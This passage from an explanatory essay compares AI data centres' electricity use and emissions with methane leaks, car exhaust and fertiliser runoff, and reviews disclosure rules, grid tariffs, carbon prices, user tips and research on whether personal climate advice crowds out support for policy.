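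But some of the disagreement is real. Aircraft detect only the larger leaks, so researchers must estimate the rest. Williams and colleagues compared their work with that of Sherwin's team, which took most of its aerial measurements from an earlier study. Across seven aerial surveys, Sherwin's team attributed an average of 31% more methane to the leaks that aircraft detected than the earlier study had, because it made different assumptions about how often a leak seen only once or twice was active. It also attributed 52% less to leaks too small to detect from the air.

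Newer evidence hasn't settled the matter. *Duration of super-emitting oil and gas methane sources* (2026) describes a spring 2024 aerial survey of the New Mexico part of the Permian Basin, a huge oil and gas region, that found more than 500 sources emitting over 100 kg of methane an hour. These sources accounted for an estimated half or so of the area's emissions, with a range of 37% to 73%. Williams and colleagues had estimated only about 20% for the whole basin.

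Large and small leaks need different remedies. Aircraft and satellites can direct repair crews to the largest leaks within days. The New Mexico survey found 18 sources that emitted throughout the two and a half weeks of flights, and these would be obvious places to start. Small sites need regular visits or cheap sensors. Omara and colleagues cite a study in which a single round of inspection and repair cut emissions at oil and gas sites by 44%. Regulators could also reach most small wells through a manageable number of companies, since 770 of the country's more than 11,000 operators own 77% of the low-production sites.

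Sometimes one type of equipment would control nearly all the small sources. In *Quantifying Methane Emissions from Oil Fields in the Central Valley of CA*, Finnegan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured 172 wells in two Californian oil fields. As expected, the worst 5.7% released at least half of the methane. Wells that vented gas through an open pipe emitted an average of 1.26 kg an hour, compared with 0.01 kg for wells with a gas collection system. Wells without such a system accounted for 98.5% of the emissions. Installing one on every well would remove the need to search for the worst leaks.

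National emissions haven't clearly fallen. Measurement-based estimates are 13 million tonnes for 2015 and 14.6 million for 2021, though they don't cover exactly the same equipment and the second has a range of 12.7 to 16.8 million. Official figures are a poor guide to progress, because the EPA's inventory is less than half the 2021 estimate. *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins* (Williams, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) found that satellite measurements from 2024 and 2025 also exceeded the official inventories.

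### Car exhaust

Americans had more than 100 million motor vehicles in 1970. The EPA later estimated that these vehicles released about 150 million tonnes of carbon monoxide a year, or about 1.4 tonnes each. That was around 80% of the country's emissions of this poisonous gas. Exhaust also contained unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides, which react in sunlight to form smog.

Drivers could do little on their own, because no manufacturer sold a clean car and one clean car would not have cleared the air over its owner's street. In 1970 Congress required manufacturers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel from new cars by 90% within about five years. Four companies made most of the cars built in the United States, so officials could test a few models instead of supervising 100 million drivers.

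The manufacturers' main solution was the *catalytic converter*, which appeared on most new American cars from the 1975 model year. Exhaust flows through a honeycomb coated with metals such as platinum, where carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Later converters also break nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and oxygen. Leaded petrol ruins the coating, so filling stations had to sell unleaded, and lead pollution fell as well.

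Congress and the EPA postponed the deadlines several times, but the limits eventually became strict. A car without controls emitted about 84 grams of carbon monoxide per mile in tests, and the limit for 1981 models was 3.4 grams, or 4% of that. Americans now drive about three times as far in total as they did in 1970. If every vehicle had met the 1981 limit on the road, three times the driving would have produced 12% of the original emissions (3 × 4%). Actual carbon monoxide emissions from road vehicles have fallen by about 90%. The number of standby devices also grew, but standby power per device did not fall enough to offset the growth.

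Progress was gradual because the limits applied to new cars, and owners kept their old ones for a decade or more. Some converters also failed. Around 1990, Donald Stedman's group at the University of Denver measured passing cars with an infrared beam and found that about a tenth of them emitted roughly half of the carbon monoxide. Many states therefore also required regular inspections. As with gas wells, setting a standard for all sources and finding the worst ones each solved part of the problem.

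Catalytic converters did not reduce carbon dioxide, and they add a little by converting carbon monoxide into it. The carbon dioxide a car emits depends on how much fuel it burns, so no cheap addition to the exhaust pipe can remove it. To reduce it, manufacturers have to build cars that burn less fuel or none, but meanwhile people have driven further and bought heavier vehicles.

### Fertiliser runoff

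The Mississippi and its tributaries drain about 40% of the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii, including most of the country's maize and soybean fields. Crops take up only part of the nitrogen in fertiliser and manure, and rain washes some of the rest into streams. A Midwestern maize field commonly loses 20 to 40 kg of nitrogen per hectare each year, so a 200-hectare farm might lose 4 to 8 tonnes. The basin has hundreds of thousands of farms, and its rivers carry roughly 1.5 million tonnes of nitrogen a year to the Gulf of Mexico. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimated in 2008 that over 70% of that nitrogen came from agriculture.

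In the Gulf, the nitrogen feeds algae, which die and sink. As they decay, they use up the oxygen near the seabed. Fish and shrimp leave, and animals that can't may die. The resulting *dead zone* forms every summer off Louisiana and Texas. It has averaged 5,223 square miles over 39 years, nearly the area of Connecticut, and reached a record 8,776 in 2017, according to a June forecast by NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and weather agency.

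In 2001, the Hypoxia Task Force, a partnership of federal agencies and states, set a goal of shrinking the dead zone to about 1,900 square miles by 2015. It later moved the deadline to 2035. The Louisiana State University forecast *2026 ‘Dead Zone’ May Remain Three Times Larger than the Goal Established in 2001* (2026) identifies nitrogen from the Mississippi watershed as the main cause of the zone.

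In the 2026 survey, the dead zone covered only 1,332 square miles, the second-smallest area in 40 years of measurements and far below the 7,027 that NOAA had forecast. NOAA (2026) explained that Tropical Storm Bertha had just mixed oxygen down to the seabed. The river had also carried less water than usual since May, according to Gulf Hypoxia's *2026 ‘Dead Zone’ Is Smaller than Average following Tropical Storm Bertha* (2026).

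The task force judges its progress by a five-year average, which is now 3,745 square miles, almost twice the goal. Without 2026, the average is about 4,350. If the 2026 zone had been as large as NOAA forecast, the five-year average would be about 4,900. The EPA reports that state action helped meet a 2025 target for reducing nitrogen, so there has been some progress. But one storm lowered the average more than many years of policy might have.

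Control has been weak partly because of the law. The Clean Water Act of 1972 requires a permit for any *point source*, such as a factory or sewage works that discharges through a pipe, but Congress exempted rainwater running off farmland and water returning from irrigated fields. Some farm pollution also comes out of pipes, because many Midwestern fields have underground drains. In 2015 the water utility in Des Moines, Iowa, which has to remove nitrate from its drinking water, sued the districts that manage such drains upstream. A federal judge dismissed the case two years later.

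Farm runoff would be hard to regulate even without the exemption. An official can test a television or a car before it goes on sale, but the nitrogen that leaves a field depends on the soil, the crop, the timing of the fertiliser and the weather. Two farmers who do the same thing can therefore cause different amounts of pollution. Measuring every field would be expensive, and no single device can fix the problem on all of them.

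Available measures include applying less fertiliser, applying it closer to when crops need it, growing plants on bare fields over the winter, and restoring wetlands that remove nitrogen from water. Farmers bear much of the cost, while most of the benefit goes to people downstream, such as shrimp fishers hundreds of miles away. Extra fertiliser is also fairly cheap insurance against a poor harvest. American policy has therefore relied mainly on advice, subsidies and voluntary programmes.

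Even a strict policy would take a long time to work, because soil and groundwater hold nitrogen from past decades. Van Meter, Van Cappellen and Basu calculated in *Science* in 2018 that meeting the Gulf goal would still take decades even if farmers stopped losing nitrogen altogether. A state that pays for improvements now may see little change in the dead zone until several elections later.

### The four cases side by side

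The figures for standby power and car exhaust date from before most of the controls. Those for methane cover only low-production wells.

| Source | Size of one source | Number of sources | Total | Share of the whole | Control and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby power | 1 to 20 watts per appliance | Dozens in a typical home | About 5 gigawatts in the United States | 5% to 10% of US household electricity | Limits on new products; use per device fell, but more devices offset the savings |
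| Methane from low-production wells | 0.8 kg an hour per site on average | 565,000 sites | About 4 million tonnes a year | About half of methane from US well sites | Inspection, repair and gas collection; these work at individual sites, but there is no clear national fall |
| Car exhaust | About 1.4 tonnes of carbon monoxide a year per vehicle | More than 100 million vehicles | About 150 million tonnes a year | About 80% of US carbon monoxide in 1970 | Limits on new cars and catalytic converters; emissions fell by about 90% |
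| Fertiliser runoff | 4 to 8 tonnes of nitrogen a year from a 200-hectare maize farm | Hundreds of thousands of farms | Roughly 1 million tonnes of nitrogen a year | Over 70% of the nitrogen reaching the Gulf from the Mississippi basin | Mostly voluntary measures; the dead zone is still almost twice the size of the goal |

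## Where the comparison with leaks and pollution holds and fails

AI resembles each of these four sources in some ways. The table compares them on six questions. The answers for standby power and car exhaust describe the period before most controls.

| Question | Standby power | Methane leaks | Car exhaust | Fertiliser runoff | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the total a large share? | 5% to 10% of US household electricity | Nearly a third of US methane from human activity | About 80% of US carbon monoxide | Over 70% of the Mississippi basin's nitrogen reaching the Gulf | About 0.55% of world electricity and 0.15% of carbon dioxide |
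| Are the sources alike in size? | Roughly | No, a few dominate | Roughly | No, fields vary | No, heavy tasks dominate |
| Does the use buy something? | Very little | Nothing | Travel | Crops, and insurance against a poor harvest | Usually an answer or a finished task |
| Does harm rise steadily? | Yes | Yes | Worse where fumes collect | Jumps when oxygen runs low | Steadily for the climate, suddenly for a full grid |
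| Where is the damage? | Around power stations, and worldwide | Mostly worldwide | Mostly in cities | The Gulf | Worldwide, and near data centres |
| Who can control it? | Manufacturers | Well operators | Manufacturers | Hundreds of thousands of farmers | A few companies and their regulators |

AI differs most clearly from the other cases in its share of the total. Cars caused about 80% of American carbon monoxide emissions in 1970, so a 90% cut in their emissions would have removed 72% of the country's total. The same cut for AI-focused data centres would have removed a little over 0.1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2025. Even in Virginia, where data centres use more than a quarter of the electricity, their share is smaller than those of methane leaks, car exhaust and fertiliser runoff, though larger than that of standby power.

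AI's electricity use is most like methane leakage in that a small share of sources accounts for most of the total. The worst 5% of leaks typically release more than half of the gas, and in Garland and Heneghan's model the heaviest 10% of requests use 58% of the electricity. But while a very large leak is usually a fault that needs repair, a very large AI task may be someone's most valuable work of the day, so its size alone isn't a reason to stop it.

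Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds about as much warming as the one before, but a power grid can run out of spare capacity suddenly. If a local grid has 100 megawatts to spare, it can supply a new data centre that draws 80 megawatts, but a second one that size would require new lines or a new power station. Officials can anticipate the shortage because each data centre has to apply for a connection, whereas farmers spread fertiliser without any similar approval.

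### What AI has in common with leaks and pollution

Chatbot users can't see how much electricity their requests use. Shoppers couldn't see how much standby power a device would use either, but a household could at least read its own meter. The electricity for a chatbot request goes through the AI company's meter.

Users also don't pay for the damage, just as farmers don't compensate the shrimp fishers downstream. Many chatbots are free, and a monthly subscription usually costs the same whether the subscriber asks for recipes or long reports. Businesses often pay according to use, but the price covers the harm from emissions only if the power station has to pay for it.

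AI answers above search results are the closest match to standby power, since both use electricity without anyone asking for it. Udit Gupta, an engineer at Cornell Tech, told Knowable Magazine that turning these answers off "could be powerful" for someone who only wants to find a particular article. People can do so by choosing web-only results or adding "-ai" to a search, but they have to know about the option and remember to use it, whereas a search company can change the default for everyone at once.

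But standby power in the United States alone came to about 44 TWh a year in the 1990s, more than ten times what simple AI answers to every web search in the world would use.

### Why a request is not a leak

Repairing a gas leak deprives nobody of anything, and the operator can often sell the gas it saves. People who send fewer AI requests save electricity but go without the answers, so treating all of AI's electricity use as waste ignores what they lose.

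Still, a useful request can waste electricity. In a study for UNESCO, Ivana Drobnjak tested small models built for one job, such as translating English into Spanish, against Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1. The small models used 15 to 50 times less energy and gave better results on their own tasks, according to Knowable Magazine. Telling Llama to halve the length of its answers also halved its energy use. An oversized model is like a television's old power supply in that a better design can do the same job with less electricity.

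The size of a data centre doesn't show that it is wasteful. Masley, in *What a data center is*, imagines neighbours who each buy a tiny computer to run an AI model and then wire the computers together to save on cooling. The combined machine looks big but uses less electricity than the separate ones did, and Masley argues that a data centre is a larger version of this. The comparison is right about efficiency, but it depends on the building mostly handling small personal tasks, and ChatGPT's requests account for well under 1% of the electricity that AI-focused data centres use. A reader of the essay adds that the argument persuades only people who think the computing is worth doing.

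People use AI in many places, but data centres concentrate these uses into point sources, which also makes them easier to control. AI-focused data centres drew about 18 gigawatts on average in 2025. If each drew 50 to 100 megawatts, there were only about 180 to 360 of them in the world, whereas the United States has 565,000 low-production well sites. A handful of companies own or rent much of this capacity, choose the models and set the defaults.

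A sewage works is a better comparison than a leak. Each household adds a little, the pipes carry it all to one place, and the operator needs a permit for what it discharges. To reduce pollution, officials set extra rules for factories that put a lot of waste into the sewers, rather than asking people to flush less. Heavy business users of AI are in a similar position to those factories. *Responsibilized and powerless?* (2026) argues more generally that responsibility for climate action should match people's power and capacity to act. By that standard, most of the responsibility for AI's electricity use lies with the companies and their regulators.

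Controls could also work faster for AI than they did for cars. Owners kept their old cars for a decade or more after cleaner ones went on sale, but when an AI company switches to a more efficient model, every user's next request takes less energy. Cleaner electricity would also cut emissions without any change to the requests, whereas a litre of petrol releases the same amount of carbon dioxide wherever a car burns it. A request of 0.3 Wh causes about 0.19 g of carbon dioxide at the 640 g per kWh that Baidu reported, but only 0.03 g on a grid that releases 100 g per kWh.

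### Disclosure and efficiency standards

The European Union already requires larger data centres to report their energy performance. On 21 September 2026, the European Commission adopted a common scheme that grades data centres from A to G, according to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the scheme applies to sites with more than 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. It covers energy and water use, the reuse of waste heat, on-site clean power and the ability to use less electricity when the grid is short of power. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine the rules, and the Commission expects the first labels in 2027.

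A label helps customers and officials compare sites, but a minimum standard can rule out the worst designs. The EU doesn't have one yet. The Commission is consulting on minimum standards until 14 December and plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

In *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026), the technology trade association CCIA objects even to the labels. Geography does matter, since a data centre in Spain needs more cooling than one in Finland. But the Commission wants people to compare data centres within the same region, which partly answers the complaint.

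A larger gap in the scheme is that it rates buildings but not the models inside them. A data centre with excellent cooling can still run a model far too big for the job. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption for regulators, but not for the public. If companies published the energy each model uses for a standard set of tasks, customers could choose between models on that basis. The IEA also wants technology companies to disclose more so that grid planners can forecast demand better.

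Efficiency standards would share the main weakness of the standby limits. They can reduce the electricity needed for each unit of computing, but they don't limit how much computing companies do.

### Charging data centres for the grid

In the United States, much recent activity concerns who pays for new power lines and power stations. Many utilities have introduced *large-load tariffs*, special prices and contract terms for very big customers. AEP Ohio's tariff, described in *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026), commits a customer for 12 years, including a four-year build-up. Its minimum bill is based on 85% of the agreed capacity, even if the data centre uses less.

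In the earlier example, a utility spent $400 million a year on equipment for a data centre that never opened, and other customers' fixed costs rose from 10 to 14 cents per kWh. If the developer had to pay 85% of that cost anyway, other customers would cover only $60 million a year, and their fixed costs would rise to 10.6 cents. This protection fails if the developer goes bankrupt, so many tariffs also require collateral.

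Such tariffs have spread quickly. The energy consultancy E3, in *Large loads and data centers*, counts 25 utilities in 19 states with approved tariffs for data centres, 18 of which regulators approved in 2024 and 2025. A 2026 review of 55 tariffs and similar arrangements by the Brattle Group and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that minimum contract lengths and minimum bills are now well established, according to the American Public Power Association. Upfront payments and exit fees are also becoming more common, Martucci (2026) reports in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*.

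The cost of equipment that serves a whole region is harder to divide. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) quotes an expert who says that a local upgrade is fairly easy to trace to one data centre, but that a regional upgrade raises more complex questions about who benefits. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large customers. The orders did not themselves change any tariff (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order for PJM, which covers most of Virginia, did not address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

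Federal and state regulators have moved unevenly since then:

- In September, Texas dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and extended deadlines for developers, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. The fee would have made it more expensive to hold a place in the state's enormous queue for a project that might never go ahead.
- In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large customers that lack matching new generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory.
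- In the same month, FERC approved Duke Energy's rules for large customers in the Carolinas. One commissioner, David Rosner, said that consumer protections are "inadequate across the country", according to Howland (2026), in *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*.
- In November, PJM proposed to study new power plants and new large customers together in a single one-year review, as Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports.

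Tariffs can protect household bills and discourage speculative projects, but they do little to reduce emissions, because a data centre that pays all its own costs can still run on gas.

### Clean power, carbon prices and product defaults

Clean-power requirements address emissions more directly. In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator decided that new data centres must match at least 80% of their yearly demand with additional renewable electricity generated in the country, and gave them several years to comply. Because the matching is yearly, a data centre can still draw on gas when there is no wind. Missouri has taken a weaker approach, with Ameren's tariff offering large customers four optional ways to buy or store clean power.

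A carbon price charges power stations for what they emit. The EU has had one since 2005, and data centres pay part of it through their electricity bills. The United States has no national carbon price, though some states have their own. The effect of a price of $190 a tonne, equal to the estimated damage, would be as follows:

1. Electricity that releases 0.4 kg per kWh would cost 7.6 cents more per kWh. That is more than the 6 cents large customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay for grid power now.
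2. Running one kilowatt of AI equipment for a year takes 8,760 kWh, so it would cost about $670 more.
3. Over five years, the extra cost would be about $3,300, or 7% to 8% of the $40,000 to $50,000 it takes to build and equip that kilowatt of capacity.

The carbon price would therefore give companies a strong reason to buy cleaner electricity but a much weaker reason to do less computing. A typical request would cost about two thousandths of a cent more, which no user would notice.

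Companies choose the default length of a chatbot's answers and the model that writes them, and none of these measures determines either choice. If OpenAI halved the length of ChatGPT's answers and energy use fell by half, as it did with Llama, the saving would be about 0.2 TWh a year. That would supply around 19,000 average American households, and users wouldn't have to ask for short answers. But it is only about 0.1% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025, so defaults for heavy tasks probably matter more. For example, a coding agent could use a small model for simple steps or ask the user before starting several other agents.

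### What users can do

People who only chat with AI can save very little electricity, so energy-saving advice is mainly useful to heavy users. If Hausfather cut his coding agents' electricity use by a fifth, he would save 0.6 kWh a day, which is as much as almost 1,800 ordinary requests use.

Long agent runs are the best place to start saving energy. Opening a new session for an unrelated task keeps the agent from rereading irrelevant material, and naming the relevant files can save it a search. A smaller model uses less energy per token, but that saving is lost if it fails and the user has to repeat the job with a larger one.

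For chats, the length of the answer affects energy use far more than the length of the question. Drobnjak found that halving the prompt saved only 5%, compared with 50% for halving the answer. This doesn't apply to agents, which use much of their energy rereading. Knowable Magazine reports advice to save reasoning mode for complex questions, since one version of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote about ten times as many words with it switched on. For images, Drobnjak suggests starting at low resolution and editing an existing picture where possible.

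Employers can do more than individuals. By Bahi's central estimate, 1,000 developers using coding agents 230 days a year consume about 500 MWh and cause about 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Their employer can choose the default model, limit automatic runs and ask suppliers for energy figures. Matthew Roling, the climate specialist interviewed by Kellogg Insight, suggests that business customers move their spending to the provider with the lowest emissions. But until AI companies publish comparable figures, customers will find it hard to tell which provider that is.

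### Whether personal advice weakens support for policy

If rules for data centres can achieve more than personal restraint, urging people to use AI less might do harm by distracting them from those rules. The available studies test whether this kind of distraction happens with other climate habits, such as recycling.

*Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors* (Goldwert, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,895 Americans. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they could commit to 21 personal actions, such as flying less, and five collective or system-level actions, such as voting for pro-climate candidates. One group then learned how the personal actions rank by effectiveness. A second group guessed each action's rank before learning it, and a control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Everyone then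 rated the actions again.

| Group | Change in commitment to collective action |
|---|---|
| Control | 0.9 points lower |
| Learned the ranking | 2.1 points lower |
| Guessed first, then learned the ranking | 2.7 points lower |

Compared with the control group, the information reduced commitment by 1.2 to 1.8 points out of 100. This is a small change in what people said straight afterwards, and it doesn't show that any of them stopped voting or marching. The researchers gave no figures for collective actions because they had found no reliable ones, and they think such figures might have reduced or reversed the effect. The paper reports almost identical numbers for the change in how effective people thought collective action was, so one of the two sets may be a mistake.

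Madalina Vlasceanu, the study's senior author, still regards the drop as a problem, because collective action may achieve much more. Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* cites a 2021 analysis estimating that one vote in a recent Canadian election could do over 20 times as much for the climate as skipping a long flight. That estimate depends heavily on how one divides a joint result among the people who took part, as does the credit Masley gives Kate for keeping a nuclear plant open.

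Omid Ghasemi, a climate psychologist at UNSW Sydney, and colleagues found that when people's habits became greener one year, their collective action and support for climate policy did not rise or fall as a result the next year. They used yearly surveys of almost 2,800 Australians, each of whom took part at least twice between 2021 and 2024, according to Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026). People with greener habits were more likely to sign petitions and support climate policies, but the researchers conclude that habits, collective action and policy support all reflect values people already hold. Collective action and policy support declined slightly over the four years, but Lyne (2026), in *Recycling isn't a distraction, but it won't stop climate change either*, reports that Ghasemi thinks the cost of living may be the reason.

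These results are compatible because Goldwert and colleagues tested a message, while Ghasemi's group followed people's habits. A list of personal actions may briefly draw attention away from politics even if recycling itself doesn't. The Australian study is better evidence about lasting effects, though a survey can't rule out every other influence on behaviour.

Other experiments also have conflicting results. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) found that thinking about their own low-cost energy-saving measures made people in agriculture less supportive of national climate policy. In *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, participants planned and reported climate-friendly actions every day, and their activism and civic participation increased. Ghasemi's earlier research found that Australian students tended to support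 systemic change more strongly after seeing more individual actions, according to Medianet (2025).

The risk therefore seems to depend on how people present the advice. Goldwert and colleagues recommend that climate advice include collective action as well as personal habits. For AI, that would mean telling people how little a shorter chat saves, and mentioning grid charges and clean-power rules alongside the tips.
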